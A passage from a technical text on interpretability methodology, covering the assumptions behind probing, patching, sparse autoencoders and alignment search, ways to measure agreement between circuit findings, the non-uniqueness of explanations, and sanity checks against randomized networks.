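### What each method assumes

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers making causal claims should list the assumptions behind them. They checked ten well-known papers and found that none had a section doing so, although six discussed some assumptions in passing. (A follow-up on 30 papers found no such section either, but the coders read only abstracts and basic details, where one would hardly appear.)

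The table below includes two methods not yet described. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict some concept from a network's activations. To test whether the network uses the concept, the researcher ablates what the probe found. Causal-alignment search looks for the part of an activation that plays the role of a variable in a simple hypothesis about the network. The standard version is distributed alignment search (DAS). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes DAS as learning a linear map $z = Wh$ of the activation $h$, swapping some coordinates of $z$ between two inputs, and adjusting $W$ by gradient descent until the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

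The second column follows Lin and Liu, except for attribution patching, which is not on their list. The other columns mark what the methods can share when applied to the same task.

| Method | What it assumes | Linear directions | Task prompts | Network's gradients | Corrupted or paired inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with ablation | The concept sits in a few neurons or a small subspace; ablation removes all of it; the change in behaviour reflects that concept | Yes, if the probe is linear | Yes | No | No |
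| Activation patching | The patched parts cover all the causal pathways; patching wakes no dormant pathway; the metric captures the behaviour | No, if whole activations are swapped | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attribution patching | As for activation patching, and the output changes linearly with the activation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SAE | The latents are the network's own features, each is indivisible and stands for one concept, and none that matter are missing | Yes | Only when testing latents on the task | No | No |
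| DAS | The match with the hypothesis holds under intervention; the search finds a real match and not an accident of training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Activation patching and attribution patching overlap the most, because the second approximates the first on the same pairs of inputs. Comparing them tests only the approximation, which does need testing. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found only a weak correlation between the two sets of scores for edges ($R^2 = 0.27$). Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the methods on fourteen combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. They trace most of this error to how the rest of the network responds to the patch. One head in GPT-2 small that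 detects repeated names ranked 7th by activation patching and 27th by attribution patching. Because both methods use the same corrupted sentences, a flaw in those sentences will distort both sets of results, and agreement between them won't reveal it.

Probes, SAEs and DAS all look for directions in activation space. If a network stores a concept in some other form, all three could miss it or find the same rough approximation. Swapping a whole activation avoids this problem but does not show which part of the activation mattered.

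Prompts are the easiest shared source of error to overlook, because they stay the same when the method changes. *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis* (Gupta and De, 2026) gives a business example of an error that comes from the data. It pools eleven statistical methods to rank possible causes of an outcome. Average price can rank near the top as a cause of revenue merely because revenue is defined as price times volume. In a controlled test, removing pairs linked by definition from the data beforehand raised precision at the top of the list from 0.33 to 1.0.

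Intervention methods also share the assumption that the network could plausibly have produced the altered activations by itself. Grant and colleagues use simple geometry to show how this fails. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and so outside the circle. In real networks, they found similar shifts away from natural activations with DAS, with SAE reconstructions and with patching along the average difference between two classes. A shift may be harmless, but it can also activate a pathway that the network never uses on ordinary text. Several intervention methods could then agree on a mechanism that plays no part in normal operation.

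Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how serious this is by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways did nothing on any test prompt. On a task about gendered pronouns, when DAS was free to exploit pathways visible in the activity of single neurons, 81–100% of its successes depended mainly on them. In unmodified GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons working outside their normal range. But in the newer Qwen2.5-7B, DAS still succeeded at times on subject–verb agreement when Liu and Chen barred it from the directions where the real signal should lie, and about 30% of those successes relied on abnormal activity. Their detector is unreliable when every neuron stays within its normal range, so these figures may be too low.

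### Picking the next method

An analyst with a positive result can choose the next method as follows.

1. List the ways the same result could have come about if the claim were false, and pick the likeliest.
2. Find a method that could not produce that artefact but would probably detect the component if it were real.
3. Before running it, write down what the claim predicts and what the artefact predicts.
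4. If the claim survives, repeat the procedure with the next likeliest artefact.

The new method need not be as accurate as the old ones. In the calculation above, suppose the third method detects only 70% of real heads and has a false-positive rate of 40%, but cannot produce the shared artefact. If all three methods give a positive, the probability that the head is real is 0.61, compared with 0.45 when the third method is more accurate but shares the artefact.

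*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) discusses a single direction for sentiment that Tigges and colleagues trained with DAS. Swapping the direction between inputs scored 109.8% on a measure of how far the output moved, while swapping the whole activation scored exactly 100%, so the direction seemed to have a larger effect than the activation containing it. The training objective probably inflated the score, because it keeps rewarding DAS for a larger effect, though DAS may instead have isolated sentiment unusually cleanly. Rerunning DAS with a new seed would have kept the same objective and probably produced the same inflated score.

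Swapping the whole activation involves no training, so it cannot produce this artefact, and Tanyel and Ayvaz use it as their reference. They prove that when an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole:

$$e_{\text{part}} + e_{\text{rest}} \approx e_{\text{whole}}.$$

A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction, and this is not evidence that the part represents the concept more cleanly. They then retrained DAS, changing only the objective to target the effect the network itself produces. Most of the excess disappeared, both in the last activation before the output, which they tested in fourteen models, and at earlier points in the network.

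The direction may still represent sentiment, but the extra 9.8% is not evidence that it does. Swapping whole activations also uses the same sentence pairs as DAS, so both methods will be wrong if the positive and negative reviews differ in something besides sentiment. The next method should use different text. A probe trained on ordinary reviews would work, although a probe can find information the network never uses.

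## Stating the claim and measuring agreement

Two analysts can compare their results only after each has stated exactly what they found, because "we found the same circuit" can mean several things.

| What has to match | Example from indirect object identification | How to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | This head reads the output of that one | Jaccard overlap of the two lists of edges |
| Components | These 26 heads do the work | Jaccard overlap of the two lists of components |
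| Layers | Most of the work happens in the late layers | Whether both analyses name the same layers |
| Behaviour | The circuit gets these sentences right and those wrong | Accuracy and Cohen's kappa |
| Algorithm | Find the names, discard the repeated one, output the other | No standard measure |

Circuits with the same edges also have the same components and occupy the same layers, but circuits that produce the same behaviour may differ in any of these. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 small networks that all track with perfect accuracy whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. The smallest group that carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

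The same thing can happen inside a single network. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit that identifies indirect objects when everything outside it is set to zero. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges from circuits already found. One pair of circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both chose the right name every time. The two results agree completely in behaviour but conflict at the level of edges, because the circuits share only 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in either (4.1%). Random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. Because the penalty discouraged overlap, the pair shows that such conflicts exist but provides little evidence of how often they occur in ordinary analyses.

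### Jaccard overlap

The Jaccard overlap of two sets $A$ and $B$ is the number of members they share divided by the number that appear in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Suppose two analysts each report a circuit of 200 edges in GPT-2 small, and 16 edges appear in both. The two lists contain $200 + 200 - 16 = 384$ different edges, so $J = 16/384 = 0.042$. Mahale gives the value to expect from two random circuits of $k$ edges in a network with $N$ edges:

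$$\frac{k}{2N - k} = \frac{200}{2 \times 32{,}491 - 200} \approx 0.003.$$

The overlap is more than 13 times the chance level, and random circuits would share 16 or more edges less than once in a trillion attempts. Yet 184 of the 200 edges in each circuit are missing from the other. Exceeding chance is a weak test, because two methods that merely favour the same busy parts of the network would pass it. The chance level also rises with circuit size. Two random circuits of 5,000 edges have an expected Jaccard overlap of 0.083, twice the value in the example, so a Jaccard figure means little unless the circuit sizes are reported with it.

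Jaccard overlap also penalises differences in size. If a 50-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 500-edge one, their Jaccard overlap is 0.1. Dividing the number of shared edges by the size of the smaller circuit gives 1. *The Validation Gap* (2025) reports both measures for pairs of circuits that detect arithmetic errors, and the overlap relative to the smaller circuit was at least 0.75 in every model.

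Overlap also counts every edge equally. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, point out that the edge from the input to the first MLP block is often crucial, so a circuit can contain most of the right edges and fail because it lacks that one. To compare circuits for two tasks, they recommend running each circuit on the other task. Their circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category (diamonds are gems) had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. Jaccard overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot show this difference.

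### Cohen's kappa

Comparing behaviour example by example avoids the problem of deciding which edges matter, but accurate circuits will agree on most examples whatever they have in common. If two circuits are right on fractions $a$ and $b$ of the examples and their errors are unrelated, they will be both right or both wrong on a fraction

$$p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b).$$

Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement $p_o$ exceeds this:

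$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

*Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses kappa to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. Kappa is 1 if the errors fall on exactly the same examples and negative if they coincide less often than they would by chance.

If two circuits are each right on 70% of examples, chance agreement (both right or both wrong) is $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$. If their observed agreement is also 58%, kappa is 0, and knowing where one circuit fails doesn't help predict where the other does. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) notes that at 95% accuracy, chance agreement rises to 90.5%.

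The correction changes how to read published figures. Makou and colleagues report that pairs of their circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples, in models where the circuits' average accuracy ran from 88% to 96%. Circuits that accurate would agree on about 79–92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. The reported agreement therefore adds almost nothing to the case that the circuits share a mechanism, though that case has other support, chiefly that each circuit works on the others' data.

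Kappa has awkward limits of its own. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that it is undefined when both accuracies are perfect, as with Chen and colleagues' pair, and is always 0 when exactly one is. Unequal accuracies also cap it. If they differ by $d$, *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives the bound

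$$\kappa \leq \frac{(1-d)^2}{1+d^2},$$

which is 0.62 for a gap of 20 percentage points. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) adds that kappa understates agreement when one verdict is much more common than the other, so it makes sense to report the raw agreement and both accuracies too. A high kappa may also have a dull explanation. Two unrelated mechanisms will fail together if some sentences are simply harder.

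### Matching directions

To compare two SAEs, researchers must first match their latents, because latents have no fixed order. Latent 12 in one SAE may correspond to latent 9,041 in another. Researchers usually compare the latents' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and count a pair as a match if its similarity exceeds a threshold, often 0.7.

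The nearest-neighbour rule matches each latent to its most similar counterpart in the other dictionary, so several latents may share a counterpart. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose two latents in one dictionary have the following similarities to two latents in the other.

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| $a_2$ | 0.90 | 0.30 |

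Nearest neighbour matches both $a_1$ and $a_2$ to $b_1$ and reports two matches. The Hungarian algorithm pairs $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$, because $0.60 + 0.90$ is more than $0.95 + 0.30$, and only one of these pairs is above the threshold. In practice the rules rarely differ this much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that the share of matched latents hardly depended on the rule. They prefer one-to-one matching on principle, and they require both the encoder and decoder directions of a latent to match.

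Chance is a minor worry here. In a space of 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 16,384 others has a cosine of only about 0.14. The greater danger is missing a real agreement. Take three perpendicular directions, $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and compare them with

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1).$$

These are also perpendicular and span the same space, but no cosine between the two sets exceeds 0.67, so nothing matches at a threshold of 0.7. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026), where latents that did not reappear individually still spanned much the same subspace in each SAE. The claim that the network represents something in this subspace can therefore survive even when the claim that it has this feature does not.

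Cosine similarity also ignores what the latents do. One alternative is to match latents that are active on the same inputs. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) tried this on an image model and found the same ranking of SAE training methods by consistency as with cosine matching. A second alternative is to ablate both latents and compare the effects on the output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many pairs pass that test alongside the number with a high cosine.

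### Rank correlation

Attribution methods produce scores, and a common way to compare two sets of scores is to ask whether they put the components in the same order. Kendall's rank correlation takes every possible pair of components, counts the pairs $C$ that both methods order the same way and the pairs $D$ that they order differently, and computes

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges form about 528 million pairs, and only 19,900 of those pairs are within the top 200 edges. Two methods could therefore rank the top 200 in opposite orders, agree on every other pair, and still have a rank correlation above 0.9999. Disagreement about thousands of edges that have no effect can also lower the correlation.

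For circuits, the overlap between the top $n$ edges is more informative than Kendall correlation, preferably at several values of $n$. Hanna and colleagues compared edge attribution patching with a variant that uses integrated gradients. By Kendall correlation, the original method came closer to the ranking from activation patching. But the variant agreed better with activation patching about the top edges, at least for lists of up to about 50, and it found more faithful circuits on several tasks.

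### Whether to expect one answer

When we take disagreement on any of these measures as a sign that at least one analysis is flawed, we assume that there is one right answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check exhaustively. They asked whether the field's own criteria can pick out a single explanation, a property they call identifiability, after the term in statistics. They count two explanations as incompatible if both address the same behaviour at the same level of detail but propose different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different places in the network.

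Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They analyzed it from two opposite starting points.

Starting from the network, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they then looked for every way of reading its neurons as logic gates that fitted the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 readings in all, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

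Starting from the algorithm, they took two ways of computing XOR, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A", and searched for neurons that could be carrying out the intermediate steps. To test each placement of steps onto neurons, they swapped a step's value between two inputs, made the corresponding swap in the network, and checked whether the algorithm and the network still gave the same output. They found 159 placements that passed every time, including some for each algorithm.

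As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first route and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

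The totals are inflated because a circuit and the same circuit with a harmless extra connection count as two, but they also leave out explanations beyond the limits of the search. The basic difficulty remains that two different algorithms passed the same strict causal test in the same network.

Méloux and colleagues consider several responses to non-unique explanations. One is to stop asking for uniqueness and judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict or control the network. Another is to tighten the criteria, for example by requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out. A third is to require an explanation to pass many different kinds of test. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a case where it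 cannot, because the two smallest explanations are mirror images. Méloux and colleagues also allow that the evidence may never single out one explanation, much as two formulations of classical mechanics posit different entities but make identical predictions.

They acknowledge that toy networks may be unrepresentative, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. The problem seems to persist in pretrained language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of particular groups of neurons in these models and found that alternative explanations were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

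Whether a set of edges is essential to a task can depend on how the analyst states the task. Chen and colleagues looked for a core shared by all valid circuits for indirect object identification. They intersected many circuits and found three edges that alone gave 86.7% accuracy. When they barred those edges, their search no longer found good circuits for the task as a whole. But when they treated the two possible name orders as separate tasks, it found good circuits for each without any of the three edges.

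Two analysts can report different circuits without either having made a mistake. Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence that a circuit is unique than it looks, because methods that both search for the smallest circuit may miss the same alternatives.

### When two interpretations are the same

If many circuits can carry out one algorithm, comparing the algorithms directly would help. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To measure degrees of equivalence, they compare the two sets of implementations by finding the greatest distance from any member of one set to the nearest member of the other.

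Nobody can list all the implementations, so they estimate the answer by sampling. Given two networks, they make variants of each by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. They then check whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network, where "close" means that a linear transformation can turn one set of activations into the other. If the interpretations are the same, each should come out closer about half the time. With $n$ rounds of two comparisons, and $s$ the number of times the network's own variant is at least as close, the score is

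$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|,$$

which is near 1 for equivalent interpretations and 0 if the variant always wins.

Sun and Toneva tested the score on networks built to follow six known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01, so the score also detected similarity between different algorithms of the same type. On indirect object identification, where earlier work had found different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia models, the averages were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families scored higher than the 0.13 average, and Sun and Toneva do not know why.

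Making variants requires first identifying which components lie outside the circuit, so a mistake in the circuit carries over into the score. The result also depends on how abstract the interpretations are. An interpretation can be so detailed that only one setting of the weights implements it, or so abstract that it fits every network that solves the task. "Output the name that appears only once" is that abstract, so two analysts who claim nothing more specific will always agree.

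## Controls with randomized models

Two methods can agree even if neither responds to anything the network has learned. To check for this, researchers repeat the analysis on a network with the same architecture but randomized weights. If the output hardly changes, it did not depend on what the original network learned. The check works for any method that takes a network as input, and the analyst does not need to know the right answer beforehand.

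### The 2018 tests on saliency maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this control to maps that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. They used Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The main test has four steps.

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
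2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain. Inception v3 took 17 rounds.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

They also randomized one layer at a time while keeping the others as trained, to see which layers a map depends on. The results were much the same.

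To compare maps, they ranked each map's pixels by importance and correlated the rankings, once using the signed scores and once using their absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, and a measure of whether edges run in the same directions.

In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of them right. The network can only do this by memorizing, and it does no better than guessing on new images. Its weights are trained, but they contain nothing about how images relate to their true labels. If a map stays the same after a network is retrained on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses, it cannot explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

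| Method | After randomizing weights | After shuffling labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient; GradCAM (a coarse map from the last convolutional layer) | Map changes | Map changes |
| Guided backpropagation (a gradient that drops negative values on the way back); guided GradCAM | No change | Guided backpropagation still highlights most of the digit |
| Integrated gradients; gradient times input | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |

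The methods in the last row had a rank correlation near zero with signs and a high one without. Both involve multiplying by the input, which can produce this pattern even when the gradients are unrelated. Suppose we multiply an image by two unrelated random gradients, and 80% of the image's pixels are zero, as in a picture of a digit on a blank background. Both products are zero on the same 80% of pixels, so their rank correlation is about 0.98 without signs, but about 0 with them.

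Guided backpropagation produced maps much like those of an edge detector, which uses no network. Adebayo and colleagues explained the edges for a network with one convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform region and changes at an edge, so edges show up even when the weights are random. People tend to find such maps convincing because they often expect the evidence to be at an object's edges.

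### Objections to the 2018 tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task had affected the results. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture. A good map for the trained network should highlight the digit, and a good map for a random network may well do the same, so similar maps reveal little about the method. They wrote the effect of training on the map of an image $x$ as an average over tasks,

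$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\, P(T = t \mid X = x),$$

where $S$ is the map, $M_t$ a network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ a random one. Adebayo and colleagues had tested only natural tasks, for which the difference can be close to zero whatever the method.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks for which the correct map was known and differed from a random network's. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each picture put two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed. The trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the random network's map covered both objects. The evidence is a set of example maps, but it is enough to refute the general claim that guided backpropagation does not depend on the weights.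 The original failure still matters to anyone using the method on ordinary photographs, where its maps did not distinguish a trained network from a random one.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) blurred the patches that each map scored highest and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients on this test, but ranked below both under randomization. Binder and colleagues traced the conflict to two features of the randomization test.

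One is the similarity measure. SSIM multiplies a factor that compares the means of two patches $A$ and $B$ by a second factor,

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c},$$

where $c$ is a small constant. If a method outputs random noise, the covariance is zero and SSIM is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so part of the plain gradient's success may come from this.

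The other is the order of randomization. Working from the top down leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a patch of plain grass, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues proved that if the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as those in another group with the same number of activations, then under random weights the smaller activations outweigh a positive contribution from the larger ones at most about 3% of the time. Some architectures also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of such a network, its outputs stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should also have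 changed little.

This second objection is weaker at the end of the procedure, when no trained layer is left, because guided backpropagation's maps had not changed even then. Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should respond to the weights. They recommend using the test only as pass or fail, not to rank the methods that pass.

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two fixes for the model parameter randomization test (MPRT), and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber et al., 2024) presented them again. Smooth MPRT reduces the influence of noise by sampling repeatedly. Efficient MPRT randomizes the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes. It doesn't use layer order or similarity scores, the two features Binder and colleagues criticized, but it assumes that an explanation of a random network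 should be more complex.

The original version is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the layer-by-layer procedure to a new image classifier and treats low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. That inference fails because pure noise would also have low similarity. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which describes a procedure for reading a model's neurons with a fixed set of prompts, is closer to Binder and colleagues' advice. It requires nine checks for every new prompt set or model. Two compare the reading with what the arithmetic or the sampling would produce alone, and failing either one rules out interpreting the neurons. The other seven have no pass mark and only show the limits within which the reading holds.

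### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

An SAE produces a dictionary whatever activations it receives. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomized versions of each. In one version, they resampled all the weights to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and randomized the rest. A third was the model before its first training step. They also ran a control in which they fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, so a repeated token got a different vector each time.

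To score each latent automatically, a language model read texts on which the latent was active and wrote a description of it. The language model then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in new texts were ones on which the latent was active. In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomized networks overlapped, while the control with random token vectors scored close to chance. Measures of how well the SAE reconstructed the activations were often similar too. The gap between trained and randomized networks was wider in the small models, and earlier work on a one-layer transformer had found that automatic scores of this kind did separate the two.

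Descriptions of latents in random networks can be correct. Text is sparse, since any particular word is absent from most sentences, and random layers can preserve this structure. If an input is a sparse combination of directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which has the same sparse $z$ and new directions. A latent in an untrained network can therefore detect one word, and it is correct to describe it as a detector for that word, but its high score is not evidence of learned computation.

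Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many distinct tokens activated each latent. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. In the randomized models, they mostly responded to only one token or a few. Heap and colleagues claim only that average interpretability scores are a poor way to tell whether SAEs find more in a trained network than in a random one, not that SAEs find nothing more.

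### Random dictionaries on a trained network

The analyst can also keep the trained network and randomize part of the method. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with SAEs on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. An SAE has an encoder, which decides how active each latent is, and a decoder, which holds the directions. They built three handicapped versions:

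- a frozen decoder, whose directions stay at their random starting values while the encoder trains
- a frozen encoder, which fixes at random what each latent responds to
- a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

The soft-frozen version came close to ordinary SAEs. With one common SAE design, it explained 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for a fully trained SAE. With another, its latents scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90. It also did as well on a causal editing test, in which the researcher swaps latents between "Paris" and "Tokyo" so that the model puts Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French.

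This baseline is only partly random, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to some direction perpendicular to that starting point. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, that leaves plenty of room to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the decoder completely, the variance explained fell to 58%, and the editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. Learned directions therefore do improve reconstruction and causal editing.

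To probe an SAE, the researcher picks the single latent that best separates two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and uses it as a classifier. At one setting, the frozen decoder and the fully trained SAE both scored 0.70, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary. Among 73,728 latents, a few will line up with almost any concept by chance. An analyst who reports the best latent for a concept should therefore also report the best latent from a random dictionary of the same size.

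### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

Causal methods are supposed to be safer than probes because they change the network's activations and check that its behaviour changes as predicted. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that this protection depends on a restriction researchers rarely discuss, on how activations are mapped to an algorithm's variables. DAS, the causal-alignment search described earlier, uses a linear map, but the general theory of causal abstraction on which it rests allows any reversible map.

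Sutter and colleagues proved that without the restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. The proof needs fairly mild assumptions, mainly that no layer loses information about the input. Each activation then identifies the sentence that produced it, so a flexible enough map can serve as a lookup table. It can store the value that the algorithm would compute for that sentence and, when that value is altered, convert the new value back into an activation that produces the required answer.

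The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so they tried to train one. They used the indirect object identification task and an algorithm with one internal variable, which records whether the two names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With an eight-layer reversible neural network as the map, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, even with its initial random weights, although it only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. The random versions of the other Pythia models they tested matched the algorithm perfectly. The theorem does not cover these random networks because they could not do the task. Accuracy was measured on sentences held out of the map's training.

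Linear maps passed the same control because they came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. A DAS result with a linear map is therefore much better evidence than one with a flexible map. But if the network stores the variable in a non-linear form, the linear map will miss it, and the randomized control cannot detect this. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

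### Testing a finding against many random networks

One random network may score unusually high or low, so a proper comparison needs many. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating each explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against a stated alternative. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning it with MRI. The analysis, of a kind standard at the time, found brain areas that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the large number of statistical tests.

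The paper gives an equivalent of the salmon study for language models. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with fully random weights and looks for patterns in the activations that correlate with whether the review is positive. Several are nominally significant. A standard correction for multiple tests would probably remove them, as it did for the salmon. But a probe trained on the same activations also predicts sentiment better than chance, and a correction does not remove that result, because random layers preserve some information about the words.

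The proposed test handles both cases. The analyst chooses a score, such as the probe's accuracy, and computes it for the trained network. The analyst then randomizes the network $B$ times, repeats the whole analysis on each version, and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomized networks scoring at least as high}}{B + 1}.$$

Suppose a sentiment probe is 80% accurate on the trained network, and 19 of 200 randomized networks score 80% or more. Then

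$$p = \frac{1 + 19}{200 + 1} = \frac{20}{201} \approx 0.10.$$

The added 1 counts the trained network itself. If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 201, and would be in the top 20 about 10% of the time. The accuracy of 80% is therefore weak evidence that the network learned anything about sentiment, even though guessing would give only 50%. The p-value would be below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if nine or fewer of the randomized networks had scored that high.

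With $B$ randomized networks, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so getting below 0.05 takes at least 20 networks. If an analyst tests twelve layers and applies a Bonferroni correction, a layer is significant only if its p-value is below $0.05/12 \approx 0.0042$, which takes at least 240 networks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three such tests on probes, each with 100 randomized networks. For sentiment, probes on every layer of trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but their results were indistinguishable from those on the randomized versions. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers gave distinguishable results. The test measures what training added, so the other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, much of which is already available from the words themselves.

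The third test used a small Pythia model and a probe for the latitude and longitude of places. This time the randomized versions kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location ($R^2 \approx 0.45$), and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so the layers had learned something about geography. If the analysts had also randomized the embeddings, the baseline would have contained no information about places, and they could have credited the trained layers with information that was already in the embeddings.

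Each way of randomizing tests a different claim. Reinitializing a single block tests whether that block matters, and comparing the model with a partly trained checkpoint tests whether the structure appeared late in training. An analyst can also randomize the explanation, for example by comparing a circuit with random circuits of the same size. A p-value is hard to interpret unless the analyst says which of these comparisons it comes from.

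### Wrong explanations that pass

An explanation can depend on the weights and still be wrong. In an extreme case, a program could seed a random number generator with a network's weights and print the output as a saliency map. Any change to the weights would produce a completely different map, so the program would pass both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests with near-perfect scores even though its maps were worthless.

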